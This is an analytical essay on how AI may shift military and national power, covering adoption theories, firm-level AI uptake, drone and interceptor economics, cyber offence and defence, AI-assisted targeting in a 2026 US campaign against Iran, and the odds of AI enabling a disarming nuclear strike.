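AI could fall into any of the four cases, depending on what armed forces do with it. Project Maven, an American programme to analyse drone video automatically, was fairly easy to adopt because it didn't change the structure of the services or the status of their senior people. The X-47B, a drone that could take off from carriers and land on them by itself, threatened to change both, and the US military didn't fund its production, which Horowitz blames on bureaucratic resistance. Replacing a few expensive piloted aircraft with large swarms of cheap drones would be harder still, because it would change who gets promoted as well as what the air force buys.

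Horowitz wrote in 2018 that if military AI came mostly from commercial technology, many countries would adopt it quickly and the gaps between them would narrow. If it came from secret military research, or if only the richest countries could afford the computing power, the leaders would keep their advantage for longer. Smaller rich countries such as Australia, Singapore and Israel have a particular reason to invest, since AI could make up for a shortage of soldiers. In *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, Horowitz expects AI's general-purpose nature to limit the advantage of being first in most applications.

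Events since 2018 support parts of both scenarios. Open-weight models have trailed the best models by months, so many armed forces can get a good model. Horowitz was right that running a model takes far less computing power than training it, but running very many copies still takes more chips than most countries have.

*Engines of power*, which Ding wrote with Allan Dafoe, gives more weight to civilian industry. Ding and Dafoe compare AI to electricity, which affected many military innovations, spread slowly and helped armed forces partly by making their countries' economies more productive. They therefore expect AI to favour armed forces that can draw on a strong domestic AI industry. The United States has the strongest AI industry but also some of the military organisations with the most to lose from change, so the two theories imply opposite prospects for it.

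### How AI could change which assets matter

Both theories concern how well a country uses a new technology. CSET's *National Power After AI* adds that the technology can change the value of everything else a country has. Railways, for example, made the raw materials for steel more valuable, which benefited countries that already had plenty of them. Many analysts imagine AI making each side's aircraft and businesses, say, 10% better, so that the country that adopts it fastest and most widely wins. CSET thinks this overlooks changes in what makes a country strong, as well as the accidents and new vulnerabilities that AI can bring.

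CSET compares a major innovation to a change in the natural environment, which may make a former handicap useful or a former strength a burden. For example, if machines could do the work of people who retire, China's shrinking workforce would slow its growth much less, and India's young population would be less of an advantage. Electricity would matter more because machines need it, which would also favour China.

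It is hard to predict which assets will gain value. CSET suggested that AI's need for data might favour authoritarian states, which already collect extensive data on their citizens. So far, such data seems to have helped China less than a shortage of chips has hurt it. Developers trained the leading language models mostly on text and code, for which surveillance records are a poor substitute.

### How many firms use AI

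The US Census Bureau runs the best survey of AI use by American businesses, because it can reach a representative sample of them. In July 2026, 22% of firms said they had used AI in the previous two weeks, up from 18% eight months earlier, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026).

Other surveys cover different groups and topics. For a study called *Firm Data on AI*, researchers in four countries questioned chief executives, finance chiefs and other senior managers between November 2025 and January 2026, according to @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない* (2026), a Japanese news report. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* covers AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports a Goldman Sachs survey of past participants in the bank's small-business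 programme.

| Survey | Who answered | What it measured | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, July 2026 | Representative sample of American firms | Used AI in the past two weeks | 22% |
| *Firm Data on AI*, 2025–26 | About 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia | Use any AI technology | 69% (78% in the United States) |
| McKinsey, 2026 | Firms with revenue above $1 billion | Scaling up AI agents | 40% |
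| Goldman Sachs, August 2026 | 2,473 participants in its American programme | Use AI | 86% |
| Goldman Sachs, August 2026 | The same participants | Have fully integrated AI into core operations | 15% |

People who join a business training programme are probably keener on new tools than most owners, so 86% is much too high for small firms in general. Even in that group, fewer than one firm in five had fully integrated AI. Estimates also depend on how questions are worded and answers weighted. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* used Census data from late 2025 to estimate that only 11% of Americans, weighted by employment, were using AI at work to produce goods and services. The Census series that has now reached 22% was at 18% at about the same time, so the 11% and 22% figures do not belong to a single trend.

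New technologies usually spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as few firms are left to adopt them. On the simplest such curve, the odds that a firm uses the technology grow at a constant rate. A rise from 18% to 22% in eight months means the odds grow by about 46% a year. At that pace, half of American firms would use AI by the end of 2029 and 90% by late 2035. This forecast is weak because it relies on only two rounded numbers. Rounding alone could put the 90% date anywhere from about 2034 to 2039.

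Firms' profits and productivity have changed much less than their use of AI. In McKinsey's survey, the share of large firms scaling up AI agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year, while the share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. In *Firm Data on AI*, 89% of firms reported no effect on productivity over the previous three years, and the average effect on sales per employee was 0.29%. The executives surveyed used AI for about an hour and a half a week, and 28% never used it.

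They expected AI to do somewhat more over the next three years, raising productivity by 2.3% in the United States and 0.9% in Germany. If they are right, AI will raise American productivity by 1.4% relative to Germany's by the end of 2028, which is less than the euro often moves against the dollar in a month.

Software companies adopted AI early, and their results suggest one reason the gains are small. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Jones's weak-links model can explain such a gap. If writing code makes up 36% of the work behind a release, doing it 2.8 times as fast raises releases by 30%. Even instant coding would raise them by only 56%, because people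 would still have to decide what to build, test it and approve it. Downloads may not have kept pace because users have only so much time for new programs.

### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant.

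They divide the process into four stages. Researchers develop a method, companies turn it into a product, individuals learn to use the product, and organisations and laws adapt to it. Faster AI research directly speeds up only the first stage. In slides on the essay, Narayanan emphasises the gap between the first two stages, because tests of a model don't show whether products based on it are useful.

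Their companion piece, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), argues that people often mistake access for use. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, which is too short a time for anyone to reorganise their work around it. Almost a year after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. Most doctors in an American Medical Association survey said they used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before.

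The obstacle to using reasoning models, however, was easy to remove. Their use rose dramatically after OpenAI's GPT-5 began choosing between models automatically. Narayanan and Kapoor expect much more difficulty where institutions have to change together. American air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the harm from the delay is obvious. They also think AI may bring little benefit in fields such as law, where both sides in a dispute can use it to create more work for each other.

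### AI that does the work of adoption

Earlier technologies needed people to install them, redesign workplaces around them and train staff. AI that can do engineering and management could do much of this work itself. It could rewrite a company's old software, plan new procedures and train employees, and thousands of companies could use copies of it at the same time. That would weaken Ding's argument about China, because a country short of AI engineers could use AI to do their work, as long as it had enough chips.

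Critics of Narayanan and Kapoor think this possibility undermines the comparison with electricity. *AI is not normal technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI a normal technology. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, points to an interview in which Narayanan seems to foresee chief executives leaving most or all of their big decisions to AI. A technology that can run a company is not much like earlier ones, which could not manage their own introduction.

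Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the main obstacles are outside the AI system, so a better system can't remove them. An AI manager could write a new safety procedure in minutes, but a regulator would still have to approve it. Suppose a bank needs ten years to reorganise around AI, with six years of engineering, planning and training and four years of waiting for regulators and courts. If AI made the first part ten times faster, the total would fall to 4.6 years. A thousandfold speedup would save only another seven months. A bank in a second country with the same tenfold speedup but half the legal delay would finish in 2.6 years, two years sooner.

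New companies could shorten the delay further. A firm built around AI from the start has no old software or habits to replace, and it can take customers from firms that refuse to change. Licences and the need for capital would slow such firms down, especially in banking and medicine. Armed forces face no such competition at home, so they could remain slow to adopt AI even if the rest of the economy adopted it faster.

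AI companies still rely on people for much of this work. OpenAI sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to help them use its models. Narayanan and Kapoor take this as a sign that the companies no longer count on more capable AI to remove the barriers to adoption. It might equally mean that today's models cannot yet do the engineers' job. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and say this is more likely if AI systems become able to improve themselves.

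## What AI changes in conventional and cyber war

Armed forces gain little from adopting AI quickly unless it changes how wars are won. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a RAND report by Burdette and colleagues (2026), divides warfare into four contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber attack against cyber defence. According to RAND's summary, reprinted by Homeland Security News Wire, they think AI could give quantity a significant edge and make military networks harder to attack in the long run. They expect hiding to remain possible and most armies to keep a mix of centralised and decentralised command.

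### Many cheap weapons against a few expensive ones

ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes the calculation behind RAND's view of quantity. One air force has 300 excellent robotic fighters, and the other has 950 simpler ones. In an even fight, the better aircraft would shoot down nine of the simpler ones for each loss. RAND uses Lanchester's square law, a model of attrition from the First World War:

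fighting strength = effectiveness of each unit × (number of units)²

A force's strength rises with the square of its numbers because a larger force fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's fire over more targets. The better force has a strength of 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the larger force has 950², or 902,500. The larger force wins, but by the same equations it loses about 650 of its 950 aircraft.

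The nine-to-one figure comes from 1945, when the German Me 262 jet had roughly that advantage over the American P-51D. Burdette and his colleagues think no side is likely to do much better against a capable opponent. They estimate that one Chinese J-20 with a pilot costs as much as 4.7 robotic fighters roughly similar to the XQ-58 Valkyrie, an experimental drone. If both sides spend the same amount, each J-20 would have to be about 22 times as effective (4.7²) to make up for the difference in numbers. Robotic aircraft also need no cockpits or ejection seats, and an air force can store them for years like missiles instead of keeping pilots in training.

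The result depends on every aircraft being able to join the fight at once. If the battle breaks up into separate duels, a force's strength grows in proportion to its numbers rather than to their square, and 950 simple aircraft lose to a force equivalent to 2,700 of them. Limited range and a shortage of launch sites could easily break up a battle over the Pacific in this way. AI matters here because it could let hundreds of aircraft coordinate an attack, more than any human staff could direct.

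Cheap weapons mainly favour whoever can build them in large numbers. Scharre (2026), a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security, writes in *Losing the War of the Future* (*Foreign Affairs*) that Ukraine produces four million drones a year while the US Army is buying 50,000, though America's economy is 140 times the size of Ukraine's. The Pentagon's 2023 Replicator programme was supposed to deliver thousands of cheap autonomous systems quickly but delivered hundreds. The Pentagon now plans to spend over $1 billion on 340,000 drones by 2027, or about $3,000 each, and the Army wants at least a million by 2028.

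China starts from a much stronger position in small drones than the United States. The Chinese company DJI dominates the hobby drone market, from which small military drones developed, and American-built drones often still contain Chinese parts. But the United States would also gain if it could build enough drones. Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution*, think large numbers of cheap drones could help the United States deter or defeat a major power with bigger forces.

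Weak defenders also gain, because they can threaten targets that cost far more than their own weapons. Ukraine sank 13 ships of Russia's Black Sea Fleet in two years with missiles and explosive drone boats. Each boat costs about $300,000 and can cripple a warship worth hundreds of millions.

### What a military budget buys

The Composite Index of National Capability counts every dollar of military spending equally, whatever it buys. This can be misleading, as the air defence of the Gulf in 2026 shows. Iran's Shahed attack drone costs about $35,000, though Scharre cites some recent estimates of $7,000. The defender can shoot it down with weapons that vary widely in price.

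| Interceptor | Price | Defender's cost per $1 of Shahed, at $35,000 each | At $7,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot missile | $4 million | $114 | $571 |
| Coyote | $125,000 | $3.60 | $18 |
| Merops | $15,000 | $0.43 | $2.10 |

These cost-exchange ratios assume that every interceptor hits. If half of them miss, the defender's costs double.

A billion dollars buys 250 Patriot interceptors, which can stop 250 Shahed drones worth less than $9 million in total. The same sum buys about 67,000 Merops interceptors, which can stop Shaheds worth $2.3 billion at the higher Shahed price. Two countries with the same air-defence budget could therefore differ more than 250-fold in how many drones they can stop. Merops is AI-powered, according to *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), so AI contributes to this difference. The US Army War College's *Constraint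 Breeds Lethality* recommends that the American military judge purchases by cost per effect, which would make such differences visible.

The value of an interceptor also depends on what it protects. A $4 million missile is worth firing at a cheap drone if it saves a $300 million early-warning aircraft. A rich country can also afford to spend more on interceptors than its enemy spends on drones for some time. Iran launched more than 4,400 drones between 28 February and 8 April, and shooting them down with one Patriot missile each would have cost $17.6 billion, roughly 2% of a year's American military spending.

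A shortage of missiles was a more serious problem than their price. Scharre estimates that the United States used about half of its Patriots and 50 to 80% of its THAAD missiles, which intercept ballistic missiles, and will need years to replace them. Cheap interceptors can't fully replace them because they can stop slow drones but not ballistic missiles. Budgets alone will therefore be a poor guide to strength in a long war, which also depends on how much each side's factories can produce.

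### Finding and hiding

AI can combine satellite images, radio intercepts and radar returns much faster than human analysts can. This seems to favour the rich leading country, which has the most sensors and computing power, though Burdette and his colleagues expect the other side to respond with "fog of war machines". These are AI systems that would move troops when no satellite is overhead, generate false radio traffic and direct swarms of decoys.

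Decoys work because even a good detector makes mistakes. Suppose an AI system recognises nine in ten missile launchers and mistakes one in ten decoys for a launcher. If the enemy has ten launchers and ten decoys, the system picks out nine launchers and one decoy. If the enemy has 990 decoys instead, it picks out nine launchers and 99 decoys, so an attacker who fires one missile at each target wastes 92% of them.

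ScienceBlog adds a mathematical argument. Combining data from many sensors is *NP-hard*, which means that no known method finds the best answer quickly in every case. However, an army usually needs only a good answer in time, which weakens the argument. A more important limit is that no AI system, however intelligent, can analyse information that its sensors never collected.

Cheap decoys help weak defenders, especially on their own territory, but air bases cannot move to avoid attack. Iranian missiles hit several American ground radars and five refuelling aircraft, and destroyed an early-warning aircraft, a type of which the United States now has only 15. In Ukraine, drones constantly overhead have made it hard for either army to gather troops for an attack. Better detection may therefore hurt attackers more than defenders, since attackers have to come into the open. The contest between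 hiding and detection also affects mobile nuclear missiles, though an attacker would have to find nearly all of them.

### Central and delegated command

Burdette and his colleagues expect *mission command*, in which senior commanders set the aims and local units decide how to achieve them, to survive the spread of AI. AI could in theory allow one headquarters to direct an entire war, or let every drone make its own decisions. It can improve thinking at both levels of command, but headquarters and the troops at the front still each know things that the other doesn't.

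Jamming is another reason to delegate. In *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, Daniels (2026) advises the US military to assume that communications will be poor or absent in most future operations. Many Ukrainian drones can already steer themselves over the last few hundred metres if jamming cuts them off from their pilots. Scharre expects drone swarms to make armies even less hierarchical, with an officer instructing hundreds or thousands of drones that then coordinate among themselves.

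Officers who are used to acting on their own help more in this contest than money and factories do. Infobae's *Los límites del poder militar de China* (2026) cites a December 2025 Pentagon report that found junior Chinese commanders were poorly trained in improvising. AI might reduce that weakness by giving every unit a competent planner, which would help China more than the United States. But if China's leaders don't trust their officers to improvise, they may not trust AI to do it either.

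*From Data to Victory* (Grossman and Goldman, 2026) describes a race for "analytic superiority", an advantage in making sense of data, as AI spreads widely. If both sides can obtain similar models, this advantage has to come from better data, more computing power or people who use the models well. It may also come from misleading the enemy. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* suggests that control over the conditions in which decisions are made is starting to matter more than better sensors or faster weapons. A large country with abundant computing power could still lose this race if an opponent fed false information to the country's systems.

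### Cyber attack and cyber defence

Scholars have argued for decades about whether cyber conflict favours attackers. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) finds that they lean towards thinking it does but have reached no consensus. An attacker needs to find only one flaw in millions of lines of code, while the defender has to protect every line.

Few publicly known cyberattacks have had effects large enough to decide a conflict. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, thinks the main reason is a shortage of expert attackers, and that AI will ease it. Burdette and his colleagues put more weight on how AI can help defenders. If AI tools remove most flaws from software before anyone installs it, attackers will have far fewer to exploit.

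AI could favor attackers at some times and defenders at others. Suppose a network has 100 exploitable flaws and an attacker has a 5% chance of finding each. The attacker then finds at least one 99% of the time. If the defender removes 90 of the flaws, the attacker still succeeds 40% of the time. If AI also raises the chance of finding each remaining flaw to 30%, the attacker's success rate returns to 97%. The defender becomes reasonably safe only after removing nearly all the flaws. Old software makes that slow, and the AI systems that guard a network can also give attackers a way in.

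In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, which suggests that skill at cyberattacks spreads quickly. But no one was defending the institute's simulated networks, so the tests are weak evidence about whether a model could disable a real air-defence system.

That lag gives defenders some time to fix their software. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic lets several large technology companies use its Mythos model to find and repair flaws before other models can exploit them. In April 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimated that the best cyber abilities at the time would be freely available within 12 to 18 months. The institute's results suggest this could take about half as long, though the institute warned against using them to predict how soon open models would match Mythos.

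At first, the advantage in cyber war goes to the country with the best AI models and enough chips to run many copies. Later it may pass to countries that can afford to replace their old software, while poorer states with outdated systems face attackers who have downloaded good models for free.

### AI in recent wars

The American campaign against Iran in 2026 was probably the first to make significant use of large language models in combat. Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) reports that US forces struck more than 13,000 targets and used AI to combine intelligence, rank targets and assemble *strike packages*, the groups of aircraft and weapons sent on a mission. The models run inside the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform that grew out of the earlier drone-video programme. American forces often redirected aircraft to new targets mid-flight.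 Foreign Policy also reports that armed forces have used AI in Ukraine, Gaza and Venezuela.

Nobody has published a comparison of the campaign with and without AI, so AI's contribution is unknown. Scharre credits America's control of the skies to traditional air power. In 1991, long before such tools existed, the coalition against Iraq flew more than 100,000 sorties in six weeks, though many were not attacks. In Ukraine, drones now cause most Russian casualties, but people still steer most drones by remote control or program them with a simple route. Cheap aircraft so far account for much of the apparent effect of AI.

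AI did not give the United States the outcome it wanted in Iran either. When Scharre wrote in June, the Iranian government was still in power and still had tight control of the Strait of Hormuz. The fighting may not have ended in April, since analysts on ChinaTalk's *WarTalk* said in September that the war had restarted. In *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, Arquilla (2026) thinks air power failed as it had in earlier wars, and that AI encouraged the US Air Force to value speed too highly.

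His main example is a first-day attack that killed 150 people, 120 of them children, at an Iranian elementary school. He says Maven relied on data from before the school opened a decade ago, and no one checked recent satellite images. This is an essayist's account, not an official finding. Human analysts using an old file could have made the same mistake, so the case is better evidence of poor checking than of a problem specific to AI.

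Arquilla also calculates that 500 targets a day left just under three minutes to consider each one. The Air Force's goal of 1,000 an hour would leave less than four seconds. Both figures assume people examine the targets one after another. A hundred officers working in parallel would have nearly five hours for each of the same 500 targets. The number of reviewers, which Arquilla doesn't give, matters as much as the speed of the software.

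### Whether the United States still has an edge

Scharre argues that the United States has no discernible advantage in the technologies now transforming warfare and will not be able to gain one. In earlier decades it was far ahead in stealth aircraft, precision-guided weapons and satellite navigation. Now anyone can buy drones, and private companies develop the best AI, which other countries soon copy. He thinks China's armed forces will have models as good as those used against Iran within months. The advantage will then go to whoever uses them best, as it did when several navies had aircraft carriers. He cites Stephen Biddle's finding that in land wars between 1956 and 1992, the two sides' technology was on average less than three years apart.

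The Pentagon has tried to speed up its use of AI. Three million of its military and civilian staff now have access to language models, and over a million have used them. Its AI strategy of January 2026 set up a board that meets monthly to waive rules that get in the way. But reorganising an air force is much harder than using a chatbot, and Steckler counts eight bottlenecks that the US military must get past before it can transform itself with AI.

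Scharre's argument is stronger for drones than for AI, because American AI models are still some months ahead of China's and the United States has several times China's computing power. Scharre compares computing power to factories in the industrial age and wants the United States to deny China advanced chips. That policy makes sense only if the United States has an advantage in computing power to protect.

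Dennis Blair, a retired admiral who led US forces in the Pacific and was later Director of National Intelligence, is more optimistic. He argues in *Foreign Affairs* that trends in military technology now favour Taiwan and the United States, according to a summary in Semafor's *China’s doesn’t have capability to conquer Taiwan, former US Navy admiral says*. He thinks China's modernisation has only brought its maritime forces to the level of France, Japan or Britain. Infobae reports that he also thinks China has too few landing ships and that corruption and purges have weakened its officer corps. He believes new American long-range hypersonic missiles have made Chinese air defences and bases vulnerable. But he accepts that China could do enormous damage to Taiwan at any time, according to Digi24's *Ce s-ar întâmpla dacă China ar ataca Taiwanul*.

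War on the Rocks' *The Risks of Downplaying China's Military* disputes Blair's confidence that a Chinese invasion would fail. China has modified civilian ferries to launch amphibious vehicles, which partly makes up for its shortage of landing ships. It has also strengthened dozens of air bases and rapidly expanded its missile forces. An invasion might well fail, but Blair's evidence doesn't show that it would.

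Scharre and Blair disagree less than they seem to, because they are judging different tasks. Scharre focuses mainly on American forces fighting far from home against a state that can hit their bases cheaply, while Blair focuses mainly on Chinese forces trying to cross a strait and hold an island. If cheap weapons and better sensors make attacking harder, the United States loses some of its ability to punish a country like Iran, and China finds it harder to take Taiwan. The United States would then be less able to attack other countries but could protect its allies more effectively.

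The United States can protect them only with forces that are nearby and have enough ammunition. In September 2026 Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute estimated on *WarTalk* that about 40% of the US Navy's ships then at sea were in the Middle East.

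## Whether AI could overcome nuclear deterrence

A country that could win every conventional battle still can't safely invade one that could destroy its cities in return. That threat depends on a *secure second strike*, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first attack. Nine countries have nuclear weapons (Schwartz and Horowitz, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, 2026), but some of their arsenals would survive an attack much better than others. If AI could deprive China, Russia or the United States of a secure second strike, a lead in AI would be worth far more than the economic and conventional military advantages it might bring.

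### Why economic size buys less safety

The political scientist James Fearon uses North Korea to make this point in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). North Korea's economy is tiny, and its population is less than half of South Korea's, 7% of America's and 2% of China's. Before 1945, such a country would have needed a powerful ally to survive an attack by a determined great power. Now its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. The United States has thousands more warheads, but they haven't helped it stop North Korea's weapons programme.

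Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told 80,000 Hours in March 2026 that the United States and South Korea together have a thousandfold economic advantage over North Korea. If AI increased that advantage to ten thousandfold, North Korea would be about as safe from invasion as it is today.

Fearon compares intense conflicts between great powers before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the larger, stronger and more skilful side can win even if it cares less about the result. Between nuclear powers they are more like auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. Roughly,

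highest risk worth accepting = value of what is at stake ÷ cost of a nuclear war

Suppose the American government thinks removing the Kim family from power is worth a thousandth of what it would lose in a nuclear war. It should then accept at most a 0.1% risk of such a war to remove them. Kim Jong Un would lose nearly everything if he were overthrown, so he might accept almost any risk to prevent it. Neither country's GDP enters this calculation. AI could change how much risk each side would accept mainly by reducing the damage one of them would suffer in a nuclear war. If AI let the United States destroy nine tenths of the weapons that would otherwise hit American cities, and the damage fell in proportion, the acceptable risk would rise to 1%.

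Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, describe three ways to weaken a rival's second strike. A state could destroy the rival's weapons on land or at sea before launch, disable the networks that carry the launch order, or shoot down the missiles in flight.

### Submarines

Missile submarines are the hardest part of a nuclear arsenal to find. They can hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and seawater blocks radar and most other electromagnetic signals. Navies therefore rely mainly on sound, but modern submarines are very quiet and shipping is making the oceans noisier. Submarines have sometimes collided because neither detected the other.

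AI could help find submarines by combining faint traces that human analysts miss, such as weak sounds, the magnetic disturbance of a steel hull and the slight wake on the surface. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, proposes a large constellation of radar satellites to look for wakes, and other satellites that would use lasers to find submarines up to 200 metres down in clear weather. Pimpale accepts that satellites would reveal a submarine only temporarily, so underwater drones would have to keep track of it.

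If each drone could detect a submarine by sound from five miles away, covering 30 million square miles of ocean would take about 380,000 drones at once. Better AI would reduce that number considerably by extending their detection range, since doubling the range cuts the number needed by three quarters. Following each submarine from its port would take far fewer drones, but the defender can search the water around its ports for them.

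Most specialists doubt that the oceans will become transparent soon. In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (*International Security*), Eli Sanchez examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI. He found that only AI-enhanced passive sonar, which listens without sending out sound, brings a real improvement, and that this improvement is incremental. He sees no meaningful near-term threat to submarines that are hard to find today. Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026) also concludes that physics keeps the seas far from transparent for now.

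Some countries' submarines are safer than others', however. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy was fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Defenders have since had decades to learn. They can jam sensors, play recordings of submarines from decoys, or keep their submarines close to home behind sensors of their own. Fearon reports a colleague's suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could even put missile submarines in large lakes, such as Lake Superior and Lake Baikal.

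The long run is less certain. OpenAI asks readers to imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing improve ten times faster. By 2040 the field would have made a century of progress at the old pace, before the last of the US Navy's twelve new Columbia-class submarines had gone on its first deployment. The need for sea trials could slow this progress, and the same AI could help design quieter submarines and better decoys. But a navy that plans to use a submarine for decades can't rule out such rapid progress.

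The United States might also lose from such a change. Horowitz (2026) told a congressional commission that China could easily take the lead in deploying new undersea technology over the next 10 to 15 years because it has fewer industrial constraints than the United States and is more willing to use imperfect systems. Horowitz is most concerned about narrow waters such as the Taiwan Strait, so a Chinese lead there would not by itself expose American missile submarines in the open ocean.

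### Mobile launchers and silos

Russia and China carry some of their nuclear missiles on large trucks. In peacetime the trucks usually stay in garrisons, and Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* calls them sitting targets while they are there. In a crisis they drive out and hide. AI is well suited to looking for them because governments already collect more satellite images and radio intercepts than their analysts can examine. Military parades also provide pictures for training the software.

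If a launcher can drive in any direction,

area to search = π × (speed × time since it was last seen)²

If AI cut the delay between sighting a launcher and striking it from 30 minutes to 10, the area the launcher could reach in that time would shrink to a ninth of its size. The defender could quadruple that area by doubling the launchers' speed. Launchers mostly keep to roads, which helps the searcher, but the defender can hang netting over the roads, build tunnels and send out decoys. In a war, it could also attack the searcher's satellites. Lalwani and Winter-Levy stress that many of these measures are cheap and need no advanced technology, so a country doesn't have to match its rival's AI to protect its launchers.

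Silos can't move, and the enemy knows where they are. An attacker needs almost a direct hit to destroy one. Pimpale cites a secret American study from 1983, which found that under generous assumptions the new MX missile might have destroyed all 1,398 Soviet silos. Better guidance would make silos even more vulnerable.

The main protection for missiles in silos is to launch them before the attacking warheads arrive, a policy known as *launch on warning*. Land-based missiles take about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. Pimpale points out that a submarine near the coast could fire on a low trajectory and cover 2,000 kilometres in 10 minutes, while leaders would need at least 15 to assess the attack and order a response. The defender can build more silos or prepare to launch faster, but launching faster leaves less time to notice a false alarm. In 1983 a Soviet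 warning system falsely reported an American attack, and the watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported it as a malfunction.

### Command systems

A country can't retaliate if nobody can give or receive the order. American nuclear command and control has more than 150 systems, including airborne command posts and infrared satellites that detect launches. Winter-Levy thinks hacking is the most plausible way for AI to threaten such networks, and also the hardest to assess. Even a short delay in the order would give an attacker more time to destroy silos and launchers.

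Nuclear command networks are probably among the best protected in the world, with some bunkers 700 metres underground. Their operators, like attackers, can use AI to look for flaws. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, add that the weapons themselves use old, simple technology and have no network connection to hack. Fearon expects governments to separate more of their nuclear systems from outside networks in response to a growing threat from AI. An attacker can't rehearse against the real network, because a test might look like the start of a war.

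Some countries have arranged to retaliate even if their leaders are dead. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. Accounts differ, but *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* reports that in most of them, the system would pass launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and got no response from the General Staff.

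AI could make such systems more attractive. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) quotes two American analysts, Lowther and McGiffin, who argued in 2019 that the United States might need an automated response system based on AI. A rival that believed the system would work would gain little by attacking American commanders, but a faulty sensor might start a war. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that states take fewer risks of this kind when they trust their ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) reports that the Pentagon currently uses AI to protect nuclear command systems from hackers but otherwise gives AI low priority in those systems.

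### Missile defence

A missile shield would have to detect a launch, track perhaps hundreds of objects moving at 20 times the speed of sound and hit them, all in under half an hour. Pimpale says the United States has 44 interceptors for this purpose, each with a 55% chance of success. If one submarine fired 100 warheads and each interceptor aimed at a different one, the interceptors would destroy about 24 warheads and the other 76 would get through.

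AI could improve missile defense by predicting flight paths better, distinguishing warheads from decoys and helping engineers design lighter interceptors. But it would need reliable data about enemy decoys, and rivals can hide their missile tests or stage misleading ones. They can also build decoys more cheaply than the United States can build interceptors, or use missiles that change course unpredictably. Winter-Levy says Americans have discussed spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

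Even a perfect missile defense would leave other ways to deliver a nuclear bomb. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could cross an ocean by itself, and Fearon thinks a bomb could also be smuggled in. To prevent all of these attacks, an AI system would have to monitor ports, borders and coasts as well as the sky.

### The odds of getting every weapon

A disarming attack has to work against all of these weapons at roughly the same time. Suppose a country has 10 missile submarines and 100 mobile launchers, and an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each submarine and a 99% chance of destroying each launcher. If each outcome is independent of the others,

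chance of destroying them all = 0.95^10 × 0.99^100 ≈ 0.60 × 0.37 ≈ 22%

An attacker with these odds would therefore fail to disarm its rival nearly four times in five. To have a 95% chance of complete success, it would need about a 99.95% chance of destroying each of the 110 targets.

The next table changes one assumption at a time. In the rows with missile defence, each surviving submarine fires 100 warheads, each surviving launcher fires one, and the attacker never runs out of interceptors.

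| Assumption | Chance that no warhead gets through |
|---|---|
| All outcomes independent, no missile defence | 22% |
| Submarines all share one fate, and launchers all share another | 94% |
| Two independent attacks on every target | 97% |
| Surprise attack, with two submarines at sea and everything else certain to be destroyed | 90% |
| Independent outcomes, and defence stops 90% of warheads | 54% |
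| Independent outcomes, and defence stops 99% of warheads | 72% |

In practice, the outcomes would be correlated, because a method that finds one submarine will probably find others of the same type, and a trick that hides one may hide them all. This raises the chance of complete success but also makes failure much worse. On average, half a submarine and one launcher survive either way. But if the submarines are either all destroyed or all missed, then all ten escape in one case out of 20, with about 1,000 warheads between them.

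Attacking every target twice helps only if the second attempt can succeed where the first fails, which it can't if both missiles are aimed at the same wrong patch of sea. Missile defence works well against a few surviving launchers but much less well against a submarine. To have a 95% chance of stopping all 100 of a submarine's warheads, it would need about a 99.95% chance of stopping each one.

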